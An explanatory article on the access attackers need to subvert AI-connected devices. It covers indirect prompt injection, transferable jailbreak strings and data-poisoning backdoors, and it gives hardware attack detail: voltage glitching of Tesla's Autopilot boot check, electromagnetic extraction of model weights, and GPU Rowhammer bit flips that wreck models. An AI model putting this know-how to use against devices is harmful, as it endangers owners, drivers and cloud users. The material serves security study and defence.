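# What access an attacker needs to subvert an AI-connected device: hardware, physical signals and natural language

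## What an attacker needs, and how it is measured

An AI-connected device is a machine whose sensing, decisions or control pass through an artificial-intelligence model, such as a smart speaker, a self-driving car or a boiler that a phone assistant can switch on. Like any computer, it can be attacked by someone who opens the case or breaks into the network. But the model also acts on sounds, images and text that strangers can supply, so an attacker can instead play a sound near the microphone, or email the owner and wait for the assistant to read the message.

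An attack's *access requirement* is everything the attacker must have before the attack can work. It differs greatly between these routes and largely determines who could carry out the attack. Far more people could carry out an attack that requires somebody's email address than one that requires a chip laboratory and a month of work.

Many in the industry have rated attacks on machine-learning systems as low risk, assuming that an attacker would need specialist training, clusters of graphics processors and inside knowledge of the model. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) challenge this assumption by using emails and calendar invitations to steer Google's Gemini assistant. It is harder to say whether their point holds for devices in general, because comparing attacks that use a laser, a soldering iron or a sentence requires a common measure of what the attacker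 needs.

### One errand, twelve ways in

Suppose the owner of a household robot tells it to carry the parcel by the front door to the neighbour named on the delivery note. A microphone turns the words into a signal, and software turns the signal into text. That text goes to the model with the recent conversation, any stored memories and the delivery note, which the robot fetches from the owner's email. The camera adds pictures of the hall. The system uses all this to build a description of the scene (parcel on the mat, door shut, robot two metres away), and the model produces a plan. The plan becomes a series of *tool calls*, which are structured commands, such as one to unlock the door, that ordinary software carries out. Messages run across the robot's internal network, motors turn, the camera records the changed hall, and the process repeats.

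Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, divided a loop of this kind into twelve places where an attacker can first get a hold. Applied to the parcel, their list looks like this:

| Point of entry | What an attacker could do there |
|---|---|
| Model, data and supply chain | Doctor the training data, or a model file that the manufacturer downloads |
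| User instruction | Speak or type to the robot through the channel meant for its owner |
| Context and memory | Write an instruction into the delivery note or into a stored memory |
| Physical scene | Hang up a printed notice that the camera reads correctly |
| Sensors | Distort what the camera or microphone records, with a pattern, a light or a sound |
| World state | Forge the robot's record of its own position, or of whether the door is shut |
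| Internal reasoning | Tune an input so that it derails the model's intermediate steps |
| Task plan | Swap the neighbour's address for another |
| Action and tool interface | Alter or insert the command that unlocks the door |
| Internal network and outside services | Forge a message between components, or use stolen cloud credentials |
| Other robots | Feed in a false report from a second machine |
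| Execution control | Drive the motors directly, or freeze them |

Some newer robots use one model to turn pictures and words directly into motor commands, so several of the middle stages are not visible. The attacker still has the same options at the input and the output.

The table records where an attack enters, not how it works or where the damage shows. An attack from any row could leave a door open at the end of the errand. Liu and colleagues classify each attack by the first thing the attacker directly corrupts, a rule that matters in close cases. A sticker that makes the vision software mistake one object for another is a sensor attack. Such a sticker is an *adversarial example*, an input altered, usually by computation, so that a model misreads it. If the camera reads a notice correctly and the model then wrongly obeys it, the attack falls outside the sensor category, and a better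 camera would not help because the sensor worked correctly.

Of the 58 attacks that Liu and colleagues collected from the literature up to August 2026, 29 involved the sensors and 29 the action interface. Only two involved context and memory, where emails and fetched documents enter. Liu and colleagues warn that such counts reflect where researchers have looked and are a poor guide to where the danger lies.

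None of the twelve rows covers the chip itself. An attacker with the circuit board on a bench can disturb the processor, for example through its power supply, to cause an error the attacker can use (*fault injection*), or pick up secrets that leak through the chip's power use, radiation or timing (a *side channel*). With the chip included, the routes of attack fall under four *channels*: hardware, a physical signal or object, a network link, and natural language.

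### What the attacker must bring

An access requirement has six parts. *Position* is where the attacker has to be, whether touching the device, near it, on its network, or anywhere with an internet connection. *Knowledge* is what the attacker must know about the target, from the owner's email address to the insides of the model, and *expertise* is the training needed to use that knowledge. *Equipment* ranges from a phone to a room of graphics processors. *Time* includes both preparation and the *window of opportunity*, which is how often and for how long the conditions for the attack hold. For example, an attacker waiting in a public lobby to show a robot a sign has few chances if the robot crosses the lobby once a week. The last part is any *act by the victim* that the attack depends on, such as opening a file or asking the assistant about the day's meetings.

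An attacker's position and knowledge vary independently, though people tend to confuse them. A *white-box* attacker knows the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, while a *black-box* attacker sees only its inputs and outputs. Liu and colleagues add a grey-box attacker in between, who might know the architecture or the robot's list of skills, and they treat physical proximity as a further dimension. A passer-by with a printed notice may stand a metre from the robot and know nothing about its model, while someone on another continent may have every parameter if the maker has published them.

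An attacker can also use knowledge of one model to attack another. In 2023 researchers showed that they could compute strings of near-meaningless text that, when appended to a harmful request, made a model comply instead of refusing. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, note that strings found using one language model also worked on others. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a public model with full access to its parameters (white-box access), then try it on a product whose parameters are secret.

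Knowing a model's parameters does not give an attacker the ability to change them. Supplying an input does not change the model either, and the input's influence usually ends when it is removed, although an instruction that gets into stored memory can persist. To alter the model, an attacker needs write access to its training data, to a model file or add-on that the manufacturer will install, or to the memory that holds the parameters while the device runs. Write access is much harder to get, and the changes it allows can remain after the attacker has gone.

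An attacker using a *backdoor* needs both kinds of access at different times. During training, the attacker plants a behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen word or object appears. Triggering it later might require only a particular mug on a table. Because planting the behaviour requires access to the supply chain, Liu and colleagues class backdoors under the supply chain, however innocent the trigger. They add that attackers design good backdoors to leave ordinary performance intact, so a device that passes its normal tests may still carry one.

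### Why a model has no firm line between orders and documents

Older kinds of software had the same problem and largely solved it. When a website passes a visitor's text to a database, the visitor can try to slip in a command written in SQL, the language used to control databases. A parameterised query prevents this by passing the text in a form that the database engine can never interpret as a command. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, point out a comparable protection in processors, which can mark a region of memory as non-executable so that data stored there cannot run as a program.

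A language model has nothing to attach such a mark to. The application joins the developer's prompt $p$ and the outside material $d$ into one string, and the model $F$ computes $F(p \,\|\, d)$, in the notation of *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), where the double bar means "followed by". Whoever writes $d$ can include instructions in it. The model processes the combined string by predicting one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that at this level there are no instructions and no data, only the next token. He doubts that prompt injection will ever be prevented as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

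In modern systems, developers tag text as coming from the system, the user, an outside tool or the model's own reasoning, and train the model to give these sources different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how these tags affect the model's internal states. They wrapped identical stretches of web text in each tag and trained a classifier on the resulting states, so that it could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they applied it to a short conversation about gardening. With correct tags, the classifier gave the passages of model reasoning an average 85 per cent probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83 per cent with every tag removed, and 85 per cent with the whole conversation tagged as user text. The classifier was responding almost entirely to the style of the writing, which anyone can imitate.

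This confusion can occur without an attacker. Zverev and colleagues give the example of an email program whose model was instructed to summarise messages and ignore any requests in them. One message, a friendly note about a team outing, included a request to confirm receipt, and the model sent the confirmation.

To measure this tendency, the researchers put a short question either among the instructions or in the data, and compared the results. In one item, the task is to judge the mood of a paragraph about a product launch, and the added question asks what people call a group of crows. If the response contains the word "murder", the model has answered the question. Otherwise it has presumably treated the question as part of the text to judge. The separation score is based only on items where the expected word appears when the question is among the instructions. It is the share of those items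 in which the word is absent when the question is in the data, so a score of 1 would mean perfect separation. Every model tested fell well short, and neither careful prompting nor extra training fixed the problem without making something else worse. Those models are now old, so their scores are out of date, but the method is less dated.

There is also an attempt at a proof that no amount of training can finish the job. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider an ideal observer who looks at a piece of the model's internal representation and guesses whether it came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted pieces are equally common, the observer's lowest possible error rate is

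$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two sources produce identical distributions of representations to 1 when the distributions never overlap. Any overlap at all means some error. At the model's entrance the overlap is certain, because the word "the" gets the same numerical code whoever wrote it. Deeper in, where the model has mixed each word with its context, the authors assume an overlap and do not prove one, though they say that their main result does not need the assumption. That result also draws on a simpler point: training covers a finite number of examples, while the ways of encoding the same request are endless. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, and its conclusion concerns guarantees: it gives no estimate of how often attacks succeed.

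The theorem also does not apply to designs that process trusted and untrusted text in separate systems with a narrow interface between them, or to designs in which a conventional program outside the model decides whether each tool call runs. The second exception is important for devices because a lock can require a person to press a button, whatever the model outputs.

### Injection and jailbreak, reach and skill

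*Prompt injection* is text, speech or an image that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the system. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in an email, a web page, a sign on a wall or other material that the model will read for another user, who becomes the victim. A *jailbreak* is a request from the person addressing the model that gets it to do something it was trained to refuse.

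People use the terms "injection" and "jailbreaking" loosely, and the techniques overlap, since an injected email may use the same persuasive tricks as a jailbreak. Brodt and colleagues distinguish them by what each accomplishes. Injection gets the attacker's words into the model's input, while jailbreaking overcomes a refusal. An attacker who wants something the model would ordinarily do for its owner, like opening a window, may need only the injection. The harm is then limited by the model's *permissions*, meaning the actions that the device or its owner has allowed it to take. David C advises designers to imagine that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

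The number of people who could mount such an attack depends on reach and skill, which are easy to confuse. *Reach* is the set of people who can put an input in front of the system. *Skill* is the know-how needed to compose an input, or carry out an operation, that works. For an assistant that reads incoming email, the reach is very large because anyone with the address can write to it, but many of those people may not have the skill to write an email that makes it misbehave.

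The evidence suggests that an attacker's success depends heavily on skill. When Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary injected command in a web page and had AI agents summarise the page, the attack succeeded in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts on every model but one, and in 26 per cent on that one. They also cite work in which experienced human testers, who were free to adapt their attacks, had success rates close to 100 per cent against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

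Skill at writing prompt injections is also easier to pass on than skill at soldering, because an attacker can copy a text that already works. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* observes that attackers often build injections from ready-made templates, though some use elaborate optimisation. Brodt and colleagues expect any particular jailbreak to become less effective as companies update their models and filters.

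### Position: the four attack vectors of CVSS

Security teams already have a standard vocabulary for an attacker's position. FIRST, a US non-profit organisation, publishes the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), or CVSS, an open framework that converts the features of a software, hardware or firmware flaw into a severity score from 0 to 10. One of those features is the *attack vector*, which takes one of four values.

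| Value | FIRST's definition | FIRST's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The flawed system is tied to the network stack, and possible attackers extend "up to and including the entire Internet" | A malicious data packet from across a wide area network |
| Adjacent | The system communicates through a protocol stack, and the attack works only from "a logically adjacent topology": shared proximity, the same local network, or a restricted administrative zone | Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, a local subnet, a secure private network |
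| Local | The system is not tied to the network stack, and "the attacker's path is via read/write/execute capabilities", used directly or through another person's action | Use of the keyboard or a remote terminal; a user tricked into opening a malicious document |
| Physical | The attack "requires the attacker to physically touch or manipulate the vulnerable system", briefly or persistently | Recovery of encryption keys from a computer's memory after gaining physical access |

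Where an attack could count as either network or adjacent, FIRST tells analysts to choose network if the attacker can launch it from a wide area network. The local value includes tricking a user into opening a malicious file, even if the sender is far away. FIRST does not mention voices or beams of light in any of the four definitions.

FIRST rates remote attacks as more severe because it explicitly assumes that more people could exploit a flaw across a network than could physically access the device. The attacker's skill hardly affects the rating, because analysts must assume that the attacker already has advanced knowledge of the target. CVSS records the victim's part separately, as *user interaction*. The value is "none" if the attacker needs nobody's help, "passive" if the victim only has to use the system normally, and "active" if the victim must do something specific and deliberate.

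### The other demands: a six-factor scale

CVSS assumes a fixed level of attacker knowledge, so it doesn't measure how much an attack requires. To measure it, Nassi and colleagues adapted the threat analysis and risk assessment method in ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, to people who use AI assistants. Their likelihood scale has six factors, each worth 0 to 3 points, and a higher score means an easier attack.

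| Factor | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Laptop or smartphone | One specialised item: a graphics processor, a server or a software-defined radio | Several specialised items, such as a cluster of graphics processors | Restricted tools in the hands of threat actors, such as the Pegasus spyware |
| Expertise | Layperson with a slight understanding of computers | Someone with the computing skills of a bachelor's degree | Someone with doctoral-level skills in AI | A group of data scientists |
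| Window of opportunity | Any time | Frequent, for example at certain hours of the day | Rare, about once a month | Very rare, about once a year |
| Knowledge | None, or only what is public | The user's email address | The user's password | How the assistant works internally |
| Preparation time | Under a day | Under a week | Under a month | Under a year |
| User interaction | None | A frequent action, such as asking about recent emails | An unusual action, such as asking about recent shared documents | Extensive, such as typing in personal details |

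Five of the factors directly match parts of the access requirement, and the window of opportunity separately covers part of the time requirement. No separate factor covers the attacker's position, so it has to be taken from the CVSS attack vector.

The likelihood is the unweighted average of the six scores, and Nassi and colleagues divide its range into five bands. Because the scores are whole numbers, each band also corresponds to a range of totals out of 18, which are easier to check by hand.

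| Band | Average | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 0.6 | 0–3 |
| Unlikely | 0.6 to below 1.2 | 4–7 |
| Moderately likely | 1.2 to below 1.8 | 8–10 |
| Likely | 1.8 to below 2.4 | 11–14 |
| Very likely | 2.4 to 3.0 | 15–18 |

"Likelihood" is a slightly misleading name for this number, because it doesn't reflect whether anyone wants to carry out the attack or ever has. Nassi and colleagues also call it practicality, which is more accurate. Because the factors are averaged, an attack that scores zero on one factor and full marks on the other five still totals 15 and lands in the top band, where Nassi and colleagues also put their calendar attack.

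They score harm separately, as the worst of four kinds of impact (financial, operational, safety and privacy), and use a grid to combine harm and likelihood into an overall risk. An easy attack that does trivial harm is therefore rated low risk, while one that could kill a driver is rated medium even if its likelihood is only "unlikely".

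## A car's driving computer on the workbench

The "physical" attack vector, one of four in CVSS, requires the attacker to touch the machine. Someone who wants to study a product, and has no particular victim in mind, can meet that requirement by buying one. In 2023 three doctoral students at TU Berlin, Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob, got the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, to start up with software that Tesla had not approved. They worked on a circuit board from a scrapped car. That December they presented the attack at 37C3, the yearly congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association.

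### How a voltage drop defeats a boot check

The Autopilot computer uses *secure boot*, so at start-up it runs software only after checking its digital signature. The maker signs the software with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public certificate can check the signature. The checks form a chain that starts with a small program fixed permanently in the processor. This program reads Tesla's root certificate from a separate flash memory chip, computes a short fingerprint of it (a *hash*) and compares this with one stored in the processor. If the two match, the computer uses the root certificate to check a second certificate, the second to check a third, and so on down to the operating system.

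An attacker with the board can rewrite the flash chip to install their own root certificate, then sign everything below it with their own keys. The only obstacle is the first comparison, where the fingerprints will differ and the computer won't start.

The Berlin team disrupted that comparison by briefly lowering the chip's supply voltage. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, but the clock keeps running at the same speed, so the processor may load a wrong value or skip a step. If this happens during the comparison, the start-up program can carry on as though the fingerprints had matched. The attacker needs only this one fault, because their signatures are valid under their own certificate and so pass every later check.

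In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues describe the steps for attacking HW4, the Autopilot computer that Tesla introduced in 2023. They say the attack is mostly the same as on the older HW3. The processor that runs the security checks has its own power line, so they could disturb its supply without affecting the rest of the chip. They removed capacitors that would have smoothed out a brief voltage drop, disconnected the voltage regulator, and wired in transistors controlled by a Raspberry Pi Pico, a hobbyist's microcontroller. Through another connection, they watched the traffic between the processor and the flash chip to see when the processor was reading the certificate. They found the right length of voltage drop by trial and error, since shorter drops had no effect and longer ones reset the system.

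According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024), the team narrowed the timing of the fault on HW3 to a 25-microsecond window. The chip ran at 1.6 gigahertz, so that window still held about 40,000 clock cycles. Notebookcheck reported a voltage drop of 560 millivolts.

A successful glitch gave the team a recovery version of Linux that accepts remote logins. According to the talk's abstract, CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), they could then obtain root privileges (full administrative control), program code, user data, and cryptographic keys, including one unique to the board that identifies it to Tesla's servers. They also recovered a video that a previous user's car had recorded and deleted but not overwritten. Further encryption kept some of the data inaccessible.

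### Six hundred euros and several months

The students told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that their tools were worth about 600 euros, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart*. That figure understates what the attack required. According to Keysight, they spent several months getting the shape of the voltage pulse right and repeatedly modified a board that was easy to destabilise. They also already had glitching hardware they had designed themselves and experience attacking the AMD processor in Tesla's entertainment system.

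Keysight, which sells equipment for this kind of testing, called the method the most basic form of fault injection and said that any professional hardware security laboratory should be able to repeat the result with commercial tools. The claim is plausible, though Keysight has a commercial interest in making it. If it is right, an attacker with enough money could do the work in fewer months.

Nearly all the effort goes into preparation. In the later test on HW4, Kühnapfel and colleagues ran 60,083 automated attempts in half an hour, at about 33 a second, and succeeded 292 times, or about once every six seconds. A success rate of one in 206 is enough because a script can restart the board indefinitely. They measured only one chip, so another might take more or fewer attempts.

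This attack does not let a stranger take control of a passing car. The team told *Der Spiegel* that drivers had no need to worry, because an attacker would have to remove the computer and then reinstall it with the glitching equipment attached. The fault happens during start-up, so the equipment has to stay in the car and repeat it at every restart. Someone who wanted to harm one particular driver could do so with much less work by sabotaging the car with a spanner.

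### Reading a model from a chip's radiation

Unlike a glitch, which disturbs the chip, a side-channel attack uses information the chip leaks while running normally. Current flowing through a chip produces a weak electromagnetic field that varies with the calculation, and two groups have used this field to recover parts of neural networks from small AI processors.

A neural network is a stack of layers. Its designer chooses the *hyperparameters*, which are settings such as each layer's type and size, and training then sets the weights, the numbers that the layers multiply their inputs by. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the hyperparameters of models running on Google's Edge TPU, a chip for small devices. They removed the fan and heat sink from a development board and used a motorised table to move a probe across the chip in a ten-by-ten grid, looking for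 the position with the strongest electromagnetic signal. An oscilloscope recorded the signal while the chip ran the target model.

The researchers then ran their own models on the same board. The first layer had 5,528 possible combinations of settings, so they recorded the signal of each and chose the closest match to the target. They then kept that layer fixed and tried every candidate for the second. The order matters because a layer's signal depends on all the layers before it. An attacker who recorded the signals in advance would need around 5,000 recordings for the first layer and 25 million for the second.

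The method recovered an average of 99.91 per cent of the settings across 18 published models, and recovered 14 of the models without error. A typical error was reporting 963 nodes for a layer that had 965. Each layer took about three hours, so a model with 28 layers would take three and a half days, and the largest model tested, with 242 layers, would take about a month.

That accuracy depends on two assumptions that favor the attacker. Kurian and colleagues assumed that the attacker would correctly guess where any connections that skip over layers began. They also assumed that the attacker could load other models onto the device, which is easy on a development board but may be impossible on a finished product that accepts only its maker's software.

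Unlike TPUXtract, *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovered some weights, from two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are small computers with a graphics processor. The researchers replaced the heat sink with an external fan, put a probe next to capacitors near the chip, and sampled the signal ten billion times a second. Their scenario assumes that the attacker already knows the model's architecture and has a second, identical board on which to learn when each weight leaks.

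A layer multiplies inputs $x$ by weights $w$ and adds up the results, and the processor has to do this in stages. In the simplest case, the running total after stage $j$ is

$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j.$$

If the attacker knows the input and the previous total, only $w_j$ is unknown. For the 16-bit numbers on the older board, it had about 35,000 plausible values. For each one, the attacker calculates what $s_j$ would have been and how many bits would have flipped when it replaced $s_{j-1}$. More flips produce a slightly stronger signal. A single recording is far too noisy to show this, but over millions of recordings with different inputs, the correct value's predictions correlate best with the measurements. The attacker then knows $s_j$ and can move on to the next weight.

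| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Time to collect recordings | 10 days | 1 day |
| Most recordings needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time per weight afterwards | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

These are small pieces of a network with millions of parameters. At six minutes each, a million weights would take one machine more than eleven years, although the work is easy to divide among many machines. On the Orin Nano, the second layer was too hard because the chip adds four weights at a time, so the attacker has to guess all four together from $2^{32}$ combinations. Horvath and colleagues say that they lacked the computing resources to copy the whole model, but that a well-funded company or state could have enough.

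An attacker who doesn't know the model's architecture can try to identify it first. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), the same group used timing and electromagnetic signals to tell architectures apart. More recently, in *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recovered a model's inputs from the electromagnetic field around the Edge TPU. On a device that handles faces or medical images, those inputs may be worth more to an attacker than the weights.

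### From one unit to every unit

Root access to an Autopilot board gives an attacker control of that board only. The key that identifies the board to Tesla's servers is unique, so an attacker who stole it could impersonate only that car's computer. Physical access to one board becomes a threat to other cars when the attacker finds something that every unit shares.

The clearest example is *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* (Katze, 2025), a talk at the same congress two years later. It covers the Tegra X2, an Nvidia chip in the Magic Leap One headset and in Tesla's older Autopilot 2 and 2.5 computers. Katze used fault injection on a development kit to read out the chip's boot program, then found a flaw in the program's USB recovery mode. According to the talk's abstract, the flaw affects every Tegra X2 and can't be patched, because the boot program is a permanent part of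 the chip. Katze also demonstrated the exploit on Tesla's hardware. A later attacker still has to reach the USB connection, but doesn't have to repeat the fault injection.

Model weights are another secret that cars with the same hardware and software presumably share, so an attacker would need to obtain them only once. Tesla encrypts the weights that an Autopilot computer downloads, and the decrypted weights never leave a protected memory inside the neural processor. But the decryption key passes through the memory of the chip's safety processor, which is separate from the security processor, and Kühnapfel and colleagues say their attack can extract it.

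With a copy of the weights, an attacker can prepare attacks on cars that they never touch. Smith and Ingram (2025) explain in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that this white-box access lets an attacker calculate the *gradient*, which gives the direction in which to alter each pixel of an image to increase the model's error. A black-box attacker, who lacks the weights, has to find such changes by querying the model repeatedly. With a stolen copy, the attacker can do all this work at home, unobserved, and bring only the finished image to the road as a printed sign.

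Kühnapfel et al. and Horvath et al. both name adversarial attacks as a possible use of what they extracted, but neither group built one. An attacker who already controls a device has little reason to do so. Smith and Ingram note that tampering with the device's software is then often more practical than computing a deceptive input. The copied model is useful for attacking machines that the attacker can't get into.

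### When the attacker owns the device

Tesla had secure boot, and the glitch went straight through it. The usual reply is a detector on the chip that monitors the supply voltage and halts the processor when it dips. Designers can also repeat an important comparison at unpredictable moments, so that one fault no longer suffices. Keysight thought it surprising that the HW3 chip had no protection of this kind, and Kühnapfel and colleagues found no new countermeasures in HW4, only more components to desolder. (A voltage detector would be no help against memory faults that an attacker causes with software alone.)

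Keys unique to each device limit the damage from a successful attack if the attacker can't read the master key from which they are derived. On HW4 that key seems to have stayed secret. The chip loads it directly into a slot in its encryption hardware, where software can use the key but can't read it. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend such slots wherever possible. But unique keys don't protect secrets that are by design the same on every device, such as a boot program or a set of weights.

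Side channels require different defenses. Horvath and colleagues suggest shielding the chip, shuffling the order of the multiplications, or *masking*, which mixes random values into the calculation so that the signal no longer follows the real values. They warn that masking slows the calculation, possibly too much for a device that must react in real time. Nvidia acknowledged their findings and advised users to follow its guidelines on preventing physical access.

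That advice assumes that the user and the attacker are different people, but with hardware they are often the same. *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues, 2023), a talk on Tesla's entertainment system, gave three reasons for breaking into a car: curiosity, replacing its software, and switching on features that the maker had locked. Katze began after a friend complained that Magic Leap was shutting down the servers its headsets need for activation, which would have made working devices useless. An owner can work on the device for as long as they want, without having to trick anyone into clicking on something or hide what they are doing.

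Some of these owners also have a good reason to want access. According to the abstract of the Berlin talk, the security that protects Tesla's code from competitors also keeps outsiders from camera recordings that could help explain a crash. A better glitch detector would block both competitors and people seeking those recordings.

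## Flipping bits in a graphics processor without touching it

The Berlin team soldered wires to a chip's power supply to cause errors. An attacker can also cause errors in hardware just by running a program on it. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), at the University of Toronto, did this to a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Their paper, *GPUHammer*, describes how one user of a shared GPU could ruin another user's model without permission to read or change it.

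The attack is relevant to any device whose model runs in a data centre, such as a speaker that sends recordings away for processing. The attacker needs no physical access to the device or the GPU. Smith and Ingram cite a different attack, which does require the attacker to be at the machine and copies a whole model from the unencrypted traffic between a GPU and the rest of the computer. Lin and colleagues attacked image classifiers on a workstation, with no device attached.

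### How reading one row changes another

A GPU keeps a model's weights in DRAM, a type of memory that stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and tens of thousands of rows make up a *bank*. To read any data, the chip has to activate a whole row, which copies the row's contents into a buffer. The charges leak, so the memory refreshes every row regularly, about every 23 milliseconds on the GPU that the Toronto team attacked.

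Each activation makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak a little faster. Normally the next refresh restores their charge in time. In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program activates the same row thousands of times between refreshes, until a neighbouring cell has lost so much charge that its bit reads as the opposite value. Some cells use a charge to represent 1 and others 0, so flips happen in both directions. The program never writes to the neighbouring row, so the usual limits on where each program may write don't stop the attack.

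Researchers have known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for over a decade. To use it on a GPU, Lin and colleagues first had to work out which memory addresses belong to which bank, because Nvidia doesn't disclose this. They did so by timing pairs of reads. Two addresses in different rows of the same bank take longer to read together, because the chip must close one row before it opens the other. Mapping one bank took four hours.

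GPU memory is also slow to respond, so a single sequence of reads produced only about 90,000 activations in 32 milliseconds. Running many reads in parallel raised the number to about 620,000.

The last obstacle was a defence inside the memory chip that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It seemed to track at most 16 rows per bank, so the researchers overloaded it by hammering up to 24 at once, in step with the refreshes. Each row then received about 16,000 activations per refresh period. The weakest cell they found needed about 12,300 to flip, so the attack worked by a small margin.

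The researchers hammered four memory banks on each of three GPUs, for 30 hours per bank. Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory, had eight bit flips in total. A data-centre A100 and a laptop RTX 3080 had none.

### Why one bit is enough

Eight bits are a tiny fraction of 48 gigabytes, but some bits matter far more than others. A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit $s$, five exponent bits that encode a whole number $e$ from 0 to 31, and ten fraction bits that encode a whole number $f$ from 0 to 1,023. Apart from a few special cases, its value is

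$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{1024}\right).$$

A weight of 0.5 is $2^{-1}$, so $e$ is 14, or 01110 in binary. If the top exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, $e$ becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes $2^{15}$, or 32,768. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead would change the weight by less than 0.0005.

The top exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, and trained weights are usually much smaller than that, so flipping this bit multiplies almost any weight by 65,536. The resulting product can be so large that the other products barely affect the layer's sum, and the later layers then work from a meaningless total.

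Lin and colleagues tested this on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. The classifiers sort photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard collection, so random guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. The table gives the results for one of the eight flips.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
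| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

These are the worst results from 50 attempts on each model. Between attempts, the researchers shifted the model in memory so that the faulty cell fell on a different weight. The 50 attempts took about half an hour, though the average relative loss of accuracy had passed 99 per cent after eight attempts.

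The attacker also needs a weak cell in the right place. Two of the four flips the researchers tried on the models fell on the top exponent bit. The other two fell on fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. None of the flips they found could reach the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, although they expect that searching more banks would reveal one that could.

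This is a crude form of sabotage, because the attacker can't choose which mistakes the model makes and anyone using a classifier that is wrong 999 times in a thousand will soon notice. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers planted backdoors by flipping bits in ordinary computer memory, and they think attacks that use several flips could be adapted to GPUs.

### Sharing a processor with the victim

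The attacker needs *co-tenancy*, which means running programs on the same hardware as the victim. An ordinary user account is enough. Under CVSS, the attack vector is "local" even if the attacker logs in remotely.

Lin and colleagues assumed that the two users take turns on one GPU, in slices of 250 milliseconds by default, while both keep their data in its memory. A slice lasts about ten refresh periods, which is long enough to flip a bit. The attacker first looks for weak cells in memory the GPU has assigned to the attacker's own program.

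Next, the attacker has to get the victim's model onto a weak cell. Lin and colleagues assumed that both users' programs get their memory through RAPIDS Memory Manager, which many machine-learning applications use and which reuses freed memory immediately. The attacker reserves a large area around the weak cell, then frees only the piece that contains it. When the victim's program asks for memory, it gets that piece, and the attacker still controls the rows on either side. Nvidia's basic allocation function waits longer before reusing memory, and the researchers left that case for future work.

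The third condition is that *error-correcting code* (ECC) is off. ECC stores extra bits so that the memory controller can repair a flip. It is off by default on cards like the A6000. The A100 has error correction built into its memory chips, which may have hidden some flips from the researchers.

It's less clear how often strangers share a GPU in this way. Software from Nvidia and Google supports it, but Nvidia also offers one mode that gives each user separate memory channels and another that reserves whole GPUs for one customer. Both modes block the attack. The researchers also didn't show how to get onto the same GPU as a chosen victim, which may be the hardest part for an attacker with a particular target. According to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, people who manage cloud services are most at risk, and individual home or office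 users have less to fear. A car or robot that runs its model on its own board doesn't usually let strangers run programs there, so an attacker would have to break in first.

### Nvidia's advice and what it costs

Lin and colleagues told Nvidia about the flaw in January 2025. That July, Nvidia urged customers to turn on ECC and said the risk varied with the memory chip, the platform and the system's settings (The Hacker News, 2025). The advice was sound at the time because all eight flips were isolated, and ECC can repair a single flipped bit.

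On the A6000, ECC's extra bits take up about 6.5 per cent of the memory. Lin and colleagues found that memory bandwidth fell by up to 12 per cent and machine-learning programs ran 3 to 10 per cent slower. They consider these losses reasonable, but a company that rents out thousands of GPUs has a reason to leave ECC off.

Some cloud customers cannot turn ECC on. While working on a stronger attack, Lin, Qu and colleagues (*GPUThor*, 2026) rented three other models of Nvidia workstation card from a provider that had ECC off and gave them no way to change the setting.

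### From a broken model to control of the host

By early April 2026, researchers had announced three attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, that used bit flips in GPU memory to take over the computer containing the GPU. The attacks targeted the *page tables*, which record where in physical memory each program's data is. A flipped bit in one of these records can make an attacker's address refer to someone else's memory. The attackers made it refer to another page table, which they could then edit like their own data. This let them read and change everything in the GPU's memory.

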